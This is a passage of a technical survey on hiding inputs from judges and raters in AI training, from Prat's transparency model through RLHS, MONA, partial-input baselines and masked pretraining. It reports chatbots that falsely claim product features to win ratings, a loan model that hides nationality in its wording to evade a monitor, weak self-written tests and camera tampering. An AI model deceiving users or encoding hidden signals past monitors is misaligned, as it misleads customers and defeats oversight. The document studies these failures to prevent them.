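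Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that an employer can do better by seeing the consequences of an agent's actions but not the actions themselves. His worked example can be retold with an adviser who decides which projects to fund. Half of all projects are good. An able adviser always recognises a good project but can only guess about a bad one, while a poor adviser guesses about every project. Half of advisers are able. No adviser knows whether they are able, but they all want the employer to think they are.

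If the employer learns only whether each decision was right, the adviser does best by following their own judgement, and 5/8 of decisions are right. If the employer also sees the decisions, refusing a project becomes risky, because only a poor adviser would ever refuse a good one. Funding a bad project doesn't count against the adviser, because able and poor advisers make that mistake equally often. The adviser therefore funds everything, is right only half the time, and reveals nothing about their ability.

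This argument depends on funding being a sign of ability. If able advisers also recognise bad projects at least three times in four, they can refuse them without too much harm to their reputations. Advisers then follow their own judgement even when the employer watches, and seeing the decisions helps the employer identify the able ones.

The two theories differ in whether the employer can commit in advance to a pay rule that uses everything they will observe. Holmstrom assumes that the employer can, and so gives each signal the weight that produces the best incentives. In Prat's theory the employer can't, so the adviser's reward is the employer's later opinion of them. Once a decision has been made, looking at it always helps the employer assess the adviser, so secrecy works only if the employer can commit to not looking.

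A developer who calculates rewards from verified results with a fixed formula resembles Holmstrom's employer, although Holmstrom also assumes that the employer knows how each signal depends on effort. A developer who asks a judge for an overall rating is closer to Prat's employer, because the policy learns to do whatever impresses the judge. But Prat's case for hiding actions depends on the employer being able to see their consequences. He shows that when consequences are harder to observe, employers may need to hide more of the actions to prevent conformity. A rater who reads an agent's log without knowing whether the software works sees the actions but not the consequences, which is the worse half of the information to have.

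### Showing evaluators what happened next

In January 2025, two research groups proposed opposite changes to how training uses later outcomes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. They argue that people who rate a conversation as soon as it ends are rating their own forecast of the outcome, which the model can influence with false promises.

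Their main experiments used shopping chatbots. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the products had it, while one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, made a purchase decision and rated the conversation. In the hindsight version, the model gave its rating after being shown whether the chosen product met the customer's requirement. The simulated outcome does not depend on how the chatbot describes the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the description.

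Liang and colleagues gave each customer a score of −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. After training on immediate ratings, one chatbot based on Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchase scores averaged −0.71. After training on hindsight ratings, its satisfaction rating was 0.41, but purchase scores averaged 0.18. They still averaged 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, which it did less accurately.

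Two hundred people then tested chatbots based on Llama-3-8B in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the conversation immediately and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
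| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same for a chatbot that misled its customers and one that didn't. This is strong evidence for showing evaluators the outcome, but only when the outcome is a simple fact that the chatbot can't change, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

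### Withholding the outcome on purpose

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry about outcomes that an agent can manipulate. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows it, so an agent can learn to use an early step to set up a reward that it doesn't deserve later. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be:

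ordinary training: r_1 + γ · r_2 + γ² · r_3 + …

MONA: r_1 + approval_1

Here r_1 is the reward for the current step, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The overseer can think far ahead, but must not base its approval on what actually happened after the action.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten version. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

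Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and that an otherwise identical English applicant had "very little disposable income". The monitor gave almost no penalties. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the model's accuracy, which confirmed that its decisions depended on this code. With MONA, the same change had no effect, and accuracy was about as high as it could be without using nationality. MONA did not reward the rewritten application for helping the later decision, so there was no reason to encode nationality in it.

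A second experiment had a model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced simple tests that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but wrote better code, as measured by separate, high-quality tests.

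Neither experiment shows how much performance MONA loses on a task where the outcome is trustworthy. In the loan task, ordinary training scored higher only because it used forbidden information. A simple grid game gives a better idea of that loss. An agent had to push one box into a hole, but could collect the reward twice by blocking a camera. With accurate approval, MONA's agent did the task properly. As Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the agent had to take more future rewards into account to perform well, which also made it more likely to tamper with the camera.

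A more basic problem is that an overseer can't approve a good plan if they don't recognise its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. They say MONA would have had difficulty learning that move, and they do not recommend the method for current systems. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected outputs.

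Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on outcomes. They gave each rewritten loan application to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and based the approval on the resulting decision. The rewrites went back to encoding nationality in their tone, because the frozen model responded to tone too. They cite this as a reason to be cautious about hindsight, and argue that for future superhuman systems it will be safer to rely on forecasts and use other methods against single-step cheating. But the shopping experiments show that a forecast can also be easy to manipulate. The two studies differ in what counts as a good outcome. Liang and colleagues checked a product fact that the chatbot couldn't alter, while the loan data rewarded using nationality in decisions, which the developers had forbidden.

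### Fakeable cues and real outcomes

Before hiding an input from a judge, a developer can ask whether the policy could change that input without changing what really happened, as it could with a chatbot's confident tone or an agent's claim of success. The developer can also ask whether a harmful result and a good one would look the same without the input. By that test, the judge needs to see the television's actual resolution, because without it an honest recommendation and a false one can look equally good.

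Hiding a cue that the policy can fake removes a shortcut, provided the judge has other evidence of success. A developer can therefore prevent a bypass by withholding a maths question from a judge that has an answer key. Hiding the harm or success itself creates a new shortcut, because the policy can then improve its score by changing what the judge believes.

Raters need some inputs that the agent can fake. An installation log may contain the only sign of a failure, but the agent can delete it. Showing the rater the log would reward agents that suppress errors, but hiding it would leave the rater with even less evidence. The developer could instead run a small CUDA program after the agent finishes, from a system the agent can't modify, and show the rater whether it works.

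## How to compare full, partial and masked inputs

A developer who suspects that a judge is picking answers without using the trace can score the same items several times, hiding a different part of the input each time. Suppose a test has 100 word problems with four answer options each, and the policy has written a trace for every problem. The judge always sees the options and has to pick the correct one. The scores below are invented.

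| What the judge reads besides the options | Correct answers out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 |
| The question | 80 |
| The trace | 70 |
| The question and its trace | 84 |
| The question and a trace from another problem | 77 |

With only the options, the judge scores 25, the same as chance. Adding the question raises the score to 80 without any reasoning from the policy. Adding the trace instead raises it to 70, though some traces may simply state the answer. With all three inputs, the judge scores 84, so hiding the trace lowers the score by only 4 points, while hiding the question lowers it by 14. Replacing the trace with one from another problem lowers the score by 7 points, so the traces do influence some of the judge's answers.

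Developers should measure the lowest score, which is what a judge can get without the input, rather than assume it equals chance. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines tests in which a judge must find the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. On one benchmark, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. Where few failures have such a step, the answer key almost always names the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step scores well without using the run's content.

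Swapping traces also needs care, because a mismatch can be easy to spot. One image benchmark includes unanswerable items made by pairing questions with random images from other sources. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found that a classifier could often spot these items from the image alone, scoring 84 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A trace about trains is just as easy to spot next to a question about muffins, so a better substitute would come from a similar problem, such as one about another bakery with different numbers.

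### Two explanations for the same loss

The 14-point loss could mean that hiding the question removed a shortcut, which the developer would welcome. Suppose the largest option is usually correct in problems that contain the words "in total". The judge may pick that option whatever the trace contains, but it can't use this cue once the question is hidden.

But the judge may also have lost information it needed, for example if a trace gives the two muffin counts without mentioning that the problem asks for the total.

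*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that success on part of the input shows that a cue exists, but not that a model uses it when it has the rest. The question-only score of 80 therefore doesn't show that the judge relies on the question when it also has the trace. The score of 77 with swapped traces is also ambiguous, because the judge could be mostly ignoring traces, or detecting the mismatch and relying on the question instead.

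Because the judge scores the same items each time, the developer can also count how many answers changed in each direction. For example, hiding the question might make 21 correct answers wrong and 7 wrong answers correct, for a net loss of 14. In those 7 cases, the question had misled a judge that could answer correctly from the trace.

To separate the two explanations, the developer can write a second test in which the largest option is correct only a quarter of the time, even in problems that contain "in total". The policy generates new traces for these problems. The table shows two possible results, again with invented numbers.

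| What the judge reads besides the options | Original test | New test, if the judge relied on the cue | New test, if the judge needed the question to interpret the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 80 | 25 | 25 |
| The trace | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| The question and its trace | 84 | 58 | 84 |

Hiding the question now raises the judge's score by 12 points if the judge relied on the cue, but still lowers it by 14 if the judge needed the question to interpret the trace. The trace-only score stays at 70 in both cases, which suggests that the new traces are about as informative as the old ones. With the question shown, a real judge might well score between 58 and 84, because it can use the question in both ways.

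Changing the options won't stop a judge that can do the arithmetic from solving the problem itself. The developer needs problems the judge can't solve unaided, such as the sums of fifteen numbers that Viteri and colleagues used. If the judge's task is to recover the policy's answer, as in the sufficiency measure of Yu and colleagues, problems that the policy got wrong are also useful, because a judge that solves them correctly will mispredict the policy's answer.

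### Answering without the premise

Researchers developed partial-input tests to check datasets, especially those for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. The answer should depend on both sentences.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large dataset, it was right 67.0% of the time, while always choosing the most common label gave 34.3%. The hypotheses contained cues to their labels because of how crowd workers wrote them. Workers saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they often produced a false one by adding a negation. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote that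 she was not taking money for any of them. The word "cat" also signaled a false hypothesis, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets. The model clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six of them, and on one it beat the best published result from models that read both sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models, like those written by crowd workers, contain cues to the label.

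Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their classifier had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy set and 72.7% on the hard set. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues, although the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons.

Deleting the easy examples is not a reliable fix. If a developer removes every false hypothesis that contains "no", that word becomes a sign that a hypothesis is true or possibly true. A model can also learn real facts from easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across the labels, as the second word-problem test does with the largest option.

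A low score on a partial-input test can also mislead. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, proved this by constructing an example. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the pair gave away the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
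| A in the premise | true | possible | false |
| C in the premise | false | true | possible |
| E in the premise | possible | false | true |

Each code word appears once with every label, so a model given only one of the two words can do no better than chance. Given both, a model can be right every time without understanding either sentence. The lamp puzzle has the same structure.

Feng and colleagues also found a milder version in real data. A stronger hypothesis-only model scored 70.10% on SNLI. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it reached 74.6%, correctly labelling 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the extra noun was "camera". Children near cameras in the training data tended to be smiling, so the model correctly labelled the hypothesis as false.

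A judge of reasoning could have a shortcut of this kind, such as favouring any trace that repeats the numbers in the question. The judge needs both the question and the trace to apply this rule, so both partial scores could look harmless. Swapping in a trace from another problem wouldn't expose the rule either, because that trace would contain different numbers and the judge would mark it down, as a careful reader would.

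The developer could instead keep the numbers and insert an error into the reasoning, or remove the repeated numbers and leave the reasoning intact. *Auditing Failure Attribution* takes the second approach with records of agents' actions, moving one cue while leaving the agent's error in place. If the judge's answer changes, the cue must have caused the change. Research on describing a model's internal state in words applies similar edits to individual claims.

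### Answering without the image

Recent partial-input tests often remove the image from a question about an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on six benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed larger models that were given the X-rays, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

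*MMGist* (2026) gives two reasons for results like these. The wording of a question or its options can make one answer more plausible, or the model may have already learned the relevant fact. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found a way to tell these apart. They divided a benchmark into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with each part held out and compared the results with the same model's score before training.

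| Benchmark (multiple-choice questions) | Text-only score before training | Text-only score after training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench and MMStar look equally sound before training, but VSI-Bench contains many more patterns that a model can learn. More than half the answers to its counting questions, for example, are "2". A question-only score near chance is therefore weak evidence that a judge won't find shortcuts if it keeps learning during training, as it does in Viteri and colleagues' method. On MMMU, by contrast, training didn't help the text-only model, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the questions without images, which suggests that it used knowledge it already had.

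Brown and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut by deleting 54% of VSI-Bench, targeting questions with predictable answers. They then tested a video model that had trained on similar questions. Its score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The benefit of seeing the video therefore rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while deleting the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. This result lies between the two patterns in the word-problem table. The video provided needed information, but the model may also have used the shortcut when it could see the video. Some of the fall could also be because the deleted questions were easier.

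Averages can hide large differences between tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from 13 tasks and found that some scores barely changed while others fell by up to 60 points. One solution is to test each item separately. *MoGround* (2026) has a model answer every question from the image alone, the text alone and both together, and discards questions whose results don't fit the intended pattern. CapRL, a method for training models to describe images, filters its questions by whether a model can answer them without the image.

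### Blank inputs that a judge has never seen

A judge may do worse when part of its input is hidden because it lacks the missing information, or because it has never had to work with a gap in its input. All these comparisons assume the first explanation.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be. They took an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with a uniform colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers from scratch on images with the same proportion of pixels replaced, and these reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points lost, which shows that the remaining pixels still contained most of the necessary information.

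A developer can apply the same remedy by training one copy of the judge on traces alone and another on questions with traces. Both copies need training because it might improve scores even with full inputs. If the trace-only copy scored 82 and the other scored 85, the missing question would account for about 3 points, and most of the original 14-point loss would come from unfamiliarity with trace-only inputs. However, retraining measures what information the trace contains, and the original judge may be unable to use it. A retrained copy may also learn cues in the traces that the original judge did not use.

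Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, train a single model on each text twice, once in full and once with most of the words missing. Across six datasets, this reduced accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average and improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. They argue that without such training, a model's response to missing words depends partly on chance factors such as its random initial weights.

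Hase, Xie and Bansal found that marking a gap with a special blank symbol, or making the model ignore those positions, worked better than filling it with plausible content. To fill the gap, they had a language model suggest replacements for the missing words and averaged the classifier's predictions over them. The classifier's accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower with this method than with the best one. They don't explain the difference, but plausible words can introduce false information. If a developer replaces the muffin question with one about 40 eggs, the judge has to evaluate a trace that answers a different question.

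A blank can also reveal the answer. In one set of questions about tables, *From Knowing to Abstaining* found that a classifier could identify every unanswerable question from the marks left by blanking out part of the image. A developer who blanks the question only in certain kinds of items could create the same problem.

A language model's accuracy without an input can also depend on whether the prompt says the input is missing. Asadi and colleagues usually left the image out without comment, and the models often described an image that wasn't there. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Announcing the missing input could therefore make a shortcut look weaker than it is, so both versions are worth testing.

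These errors carry over into any reward that subtracts one score from another. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, where an agent earns a reward for observations that improve a model's predictions. They measure the improvement by comparing the model's log-probabilities with and without the observation. For a judge, the same calculation gives

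measured value of the question = true value + Δ(hidden) − Δ(visible)

Here Δ is the judge's average penalty for miscalibration. Suppose the question's true value is 0.5 bits. If the judge loses 0.2 bits to miscalibration whether or not it sees the question, the errors cancel and the measured value is right. If it loses 0.9 bits when the question is hidden and 0.2 when it is visible, the question appears to be worth 1.2 bits. A developer might then show the judge the question for no good reason.

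### Adjusting for leaked answers

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for leakage when measuring how well a model's explanations help a judge predict the model's answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

They first check whether the judge can predict the answer from the explanation alone. If it can, they classify the explanation as leaking. Within each group, leaking and non-leaking, they calculate

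accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input only

The final score, LAS, is the unweighted average of the two groups' results. The judge trains on examples with either the input or the explanation randomly removed, so its training covers partial inputs.

In the invented word-problem test, the judge answered 70 problems correctly from the trace alone, so those traces count as leaking. Suppose the remaining results were as follows:

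| Group (invented numbers) | Correct with the question only | Correct with both | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 leaking traces | 56 | 63 | +10 points |
| 30 non-leaking traces | 24 | 21 | −10 points |

Overall, the traces raise accuracy from 80 to 84, but LAS is zero. The traces raise accuracy when they reveal the answer and lower it otherwise.

Hase and colleagues found that explanations can do this kind of harm even when the raw score is high. With one model's explanations, the judge reached 93.72% accuracy on SNLI, but the LAS was −15.83 because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the judge. Human explanations had a LAS of 4.31 on SNLI and 14.73 on a set of common-sense questions.

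Equal weighting makes the score sensitive to small groups. About 97% of the human explanations for SNLI leaked the answer, so the other 3% determined half of the score. LAS agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.29) with a version in which three of the researchers replaced the judge. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations didn't track LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

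Hase and colleagues also used the idea in training. They rewarded explanations that helped the judge when it had the input, and penalised those that let it predict the answer without the input:

α · log p(answer | input, explanation) − (1 − α) · log p(answer | explanation)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. In one experiment on the common-sense questions, this reduced the share of leaking explanations from 85.58% to 75.21%. But across four comparisons using the more stable of two training methods, only one change in LAS was statistically significant.

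This penalty works against the aim of hiding the question from a judge. A reader can calculate 54 from the worked muffin trace without seeing the problem, so LAS would classify the trace as leaking and discourage it, while a trace-only reward would encourage it.

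## Masking experiments in image and text pretraining

Researchers were choosing what to hide from neural networks years before they used language models as judges. In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns to predict a hidden part of an image or text from the visible part, and developers then reuse the network for other tasks. This setup has no separate policy and judge, but the network can take a similar shortcut by predicting the hidden part from a trivial cue, learning little about what the image shows or the text means. Researchers can vary how much they hide and measure the effect on a separate task, which makes the trade-off between removing shortcuts and removing needed information easier to see.

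### A shortcut in the camera lens

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), Doersch, Gupta and Efros wanted a network to learn about objects from unlabelled photographs. They cut two square patches from a photo, the second from one of eight positions around the first, and trained the network to predict which position it came from. Someone who recognises a cat's ear in one patch and its paw in the other can tell that the paw belongs below.

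A line that continues from one patch into the next can reveal their relative position without the network recognising the object. Doersch and colleagues therefore left a gap of about half a patch between the two and randomly shifted each patch by up to 7 pixels. The network still learned an unexpected shortcut. Lenses focus different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras this shrinks the green colour channel towards the centre of the image, separating green from magenta. The separation varies across the photo, so the network could use it to tell roughly where each patch came from and work out their relative position.

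To confirm this, the researchers trained a network to locate single patches. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They tried two fixes. One replaces two of the three colour channels in each patch with noise. The other removes the green-magenta component of each pixel:

p′ = p − ((a · p) / (a · a)) · a, where a = (−1, 2, −1)

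Here p is the pixel's red, green and blue values. For a pure green pixel, (0, 255, 0), a · p is 510 and a · a is 6, so the formula subtracts 85 times a. The result is (85, 85, 85), which is grey. Magenta also turns grey, but the formula preserves differences between red and blue.

Both fixes discard information, since a green leaf and a grey stone can look alike without it. The second is also incomplete, because the error in locating patches rose only to 0.321. Pretraining with either fix improved object detection, from 39.8 to 45.7 or 46.3 on a 100-point scale. But Doersch and colleagues reported no detector pretrained with the original colours, so we can't tell how much the fixes gained by removing the lens cue or lost by removing colour. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) describes an attempt to lose less information by separating brightness from colour and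 blurring only the colour.

### How much two views should share

Later methods often showed a network two altered versions, or views, of the same image. In contrastive learning, the network turns each view into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when the views come from the same image and dissimilar when they don't. The network can match views only by what they share, so the choice of views determines what it can learn.

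Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, proposed that views should share everything the later task needs and nothing else. They call this the InfoMin principle, and it applies the idea behind the information bottleneck to the choice of inputs. For an image x, views v₁ and v₂, and the label y that the later task must predict, the best views minimise

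I(v₁; v₂), subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y)

In one experiment, Tian and colleagues used two small crops from the same photo as the views. They increased the distance between the crops from 64 to 384 pixels along each axis, which steadily reduced the information the crops shared. Accuracy on two image-recognition tests rose until the distance reached 128 pixels, then fell. They found similar peaks when they varied the strength of colour changes and cropping. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) also reports that accuracy peaks at an intermediate amount of shared information.

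The best views depend on the task. Tian and colleagues made videos of a handwritten digit moving over a background photo, and chose which of three features the two views shared. They then tested what the network had learned about each feature.

| What the views share | Errors naming the digit | Errors naming the background | Error locating the digit (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
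| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

When the views shared all three features, the network learned about the background and almost nothing about the digit, even though the digit was visible. Its digit error rate was 88.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. Changing the background between views removed this shortcut and cut digit errors to 14.5%, but it also removed the information needed to identify backgrounds, leaving the network close to guessing on that task.

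Tian and colleagues tested whether the right views can be found without knowing the task. They trained a second network to transform an image's colours and split them into two views that shared as little information as possible. Without labels, the network usually removed too much information. When they also trained it to preserve the information needed to classify 5,000 labelled images, accuracy rose from 81.5% with the standard red, green and blue channels to 86.0% with the learned views. The gain was only 0.4 points for a colour format that already separated brightness from colour, so choosing a good format by hand had captured most of the benefit.

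### Learning one feature at the expense of another

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) made the matching task harder, whereas the background experiment removed a shortcut by changing the views. Each image combined one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. When the comparisons were easy, the network learned colour well and the other two features poorly. When training put more weight on different images that the network had represented as similar, the network learned shape and texture better but colour worse.

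Robinson and colleagues prove why this happens in a simplified case. If all the images in each comparison have the same colour, colour can't help to match them, and the best solution ignores it. They also prove that, under their assumptions, networks that keep a given feature and networks that discard it can both reach the lowest possible training loss. A low loss therefore doesn't show which features a network has learned. Across 33 networks, those with lower loss tended to be better at recognising colour and worse at recognising shape and texture.

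Their remedy trains on the original task and a harder version at the same time. If s⁺ is the similarity of the matching pair, s_i is the similarity to the i-th non-matching image, and τ is a scaling constant, the harder loss is

−log [ e^((s⁺ − ε)/τ) / ( e^((s⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σ_i e^((s_i + ε)/τ) ) ]

A harder version of the loss makes the matching pair look less alike by ε and every other pair more alike by ε, so the features the network already uses may no longer be enough. Averaging this loss with the original improved recognition of colour, shape and texture together. On a 100-category image test, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%. In eight comparisons on other tests, the harder loss alone did about as well as the original (76.0% and 75.9% on average) and worse than the combination. A developer training a policy could similarly score some traces with the question visible and others with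 it hidden, though these experiments did not test that.

### Hiding most of a picture

In masked autoencoders, a single setting, the masking ratio, controls how much of the input is hidden. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) divide an image into 196 patches and hide a random subset. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a smaller decoder predicts the missing pixels from the encoder's output. After training, they discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

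When few patches are missing, the network can fill the gaps by extending lines and textures from neighbouring patches. Kaiming He and colleagues used a linear probe to test what the encoder had learned. A linear probe leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a simple classifier on its output. Accuracy rose from 54.6% at the lowest masking ratio to 73.5% with 75% of the patches hidden, then declined. When they retrained the whole network on labelled images, any ratio from 40% to 80% worked well, so further training removed much of the difference between ratios.

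The arrangement of the hidden patches matters as well as the number.

| Arrangement | Share hidden | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid that keeps one patch in every four | 75% | 66.0% |
| Random patches | 75% | 73.5% |
| Large blocks | 75% | 63.9% |
| Large blocks | 50% | 72.3% |

With grid masking, every hidden patch touches a visible one, so the model can fill it in by copying from its neighbours. Masking large blocks prevents this, but when the blocks cover 75% of the image, they can hide whole objects and leave nothing to infer them from. Reducing the masked share to 50% recovered most of the lost performance.

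Kaiming He and colleagues also tried giving the encoder a blank symbol for each missing patch. Linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6%. They attribute the drop to training the encoder on blanks that don't appear in the complete images it later processes. A judge trained only on complete inputs has the reverse problem when it is given inputs with blanks.

### Hiding words

Masked language models fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The best-known early one, BERT, hid 15% of tokens, and most of its successors kept that figure. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, found that the best masking ratio was about 15% for a model with 51 million parameters, 20% for one with 124 million and 40% for one with 354 million. They suggest that larger models can work with less context.

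The largest model kept about 95% of its performance on later tasks even with 80% of the tokens hidden, which makes a sentence unreadable to most people. It was very bad at guessing the missing words, so its training score, like the contrastive loss, was a poor measure of its usefulness.

Text has local shortcuts too. A model can fill the gap before "Kong" with "Hong" without reading the rest of the sentence. Random masking was about eight times as likely to hide a whole phrase of this kind at a masking ratio of 40% as at 15%. Methods that deliberately hide whole phrases worked best at lower ratios than random masking, and at their best ratios they did no better than random masking.

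But a higher masking ratio also gives the model more words to predict, and so more to learn from in each pass. Wettig and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of hiding more words by running several copies of each text with different words hidden, or by scoring only some of the hidden words. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, a natural language inference test.

| Tokens hidden in each copy | Tokens predicted in total | Accuracy |
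|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 83.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 84.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 84.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7% |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9% |

With the number of predictions fixed, hiding less text gave better results, even down to 5%. If shortcuts such as "Hong Kong" were the main problem, 5% should have done worst. The advantage of the 40% ratio came from extra predictions, which outweighed the harm from lost context. The 5% version is impractical because it needs eight passes over each text, but its result is a reason not to assume that a change works because it removed a shortcut. Kaiming He and colleagues argue that words carry more meaning than patches of pixels, which may be why filling even one gap in a text usually requires some understanding.

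### What the visible parts give away

Recent work better explains which masks let a model use shortcuts. Some newer image models predict a numerical summary of the hidden patches instead of their pixels. A slowly updated copy of the network produces the summary from the full image. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, trained such models with eight mask shapes, with 76 patches visible and 92 to predict in every case. Linear-probe accuracy was 64.3% with four large blocks, 40.8% with random patches and 40.3% with horizontal strips one patch tall.

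Strips cover as much area as blocks and are just as continuous, but every patch in a strip lies on the strip's edge, so simple interpolation can recover much of the strip. The depth of the hidden region therefore matters more than its area or continuity. *PhiJEPA* (2026) reports a similar gap in a larger model, which scored 50.2% with scattered targets and 72.1% when the targets included a large square.

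Random patches worked poorly largely because the target was trained alongside the network. A network that relies on nearby pixels produces summaries that nearby pixels can predict, which makes its task easier. Similarly, jointly trained writers and readers can develop private codes, and image-translation networks can hide signals for their own later use. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the changing target with a frozen, already well-trained network, scores on the same hardware rose from 42.1% to 67.3% with random patches and from 61.2% to 68.8% with blocks. This is indirect evidence for freezing a judge, as Shen and colleagues do, provided the judge is good.

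Deep regions can also be too deep. In video, the best mask depended on how much the researchers hid:

| Mask | Accuracy with 50% hidden | Accuracy with 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random pieces | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| Four blocks through the whole clip | 41.7% | 36.2% |
| Whole frames | 33.7% | 31.3% |

Hiding whole frames gave the worst results both times, because a network can copy a missing frame from the ones before and after it. Hiding blocks worked better than hiding random pieces when plenty of the clip was visible, but not when most of it was hidden. In another test with large hidden blocks, revealing only 100 small pieces inside them raised accuracy from 36.0% to 48.7%. Hiding 100 more pieces outside the blocks lowered it to 33.7%. The models were small, differences of a few points in the video table are within the variation between runs, and the theory failed on audio.

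### Larger models and other data

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, trained a masked autoencoder with 5.4 billion parameters on 2 billion images. They hid patches in 4 × 4 blocks because a network can fill in single missing patches by copying. With a 631-million-parameter encoder and 75% of each image hidden, moving from single patches to 2 × 2 blocks raised image-classification accuracy by 19 points, but 8 × 8 blocks gave poor results. On a grid of 16 × 16 patches, hiding three-quarters of the image in 8 × 8 blocks leaves only one corner visible.

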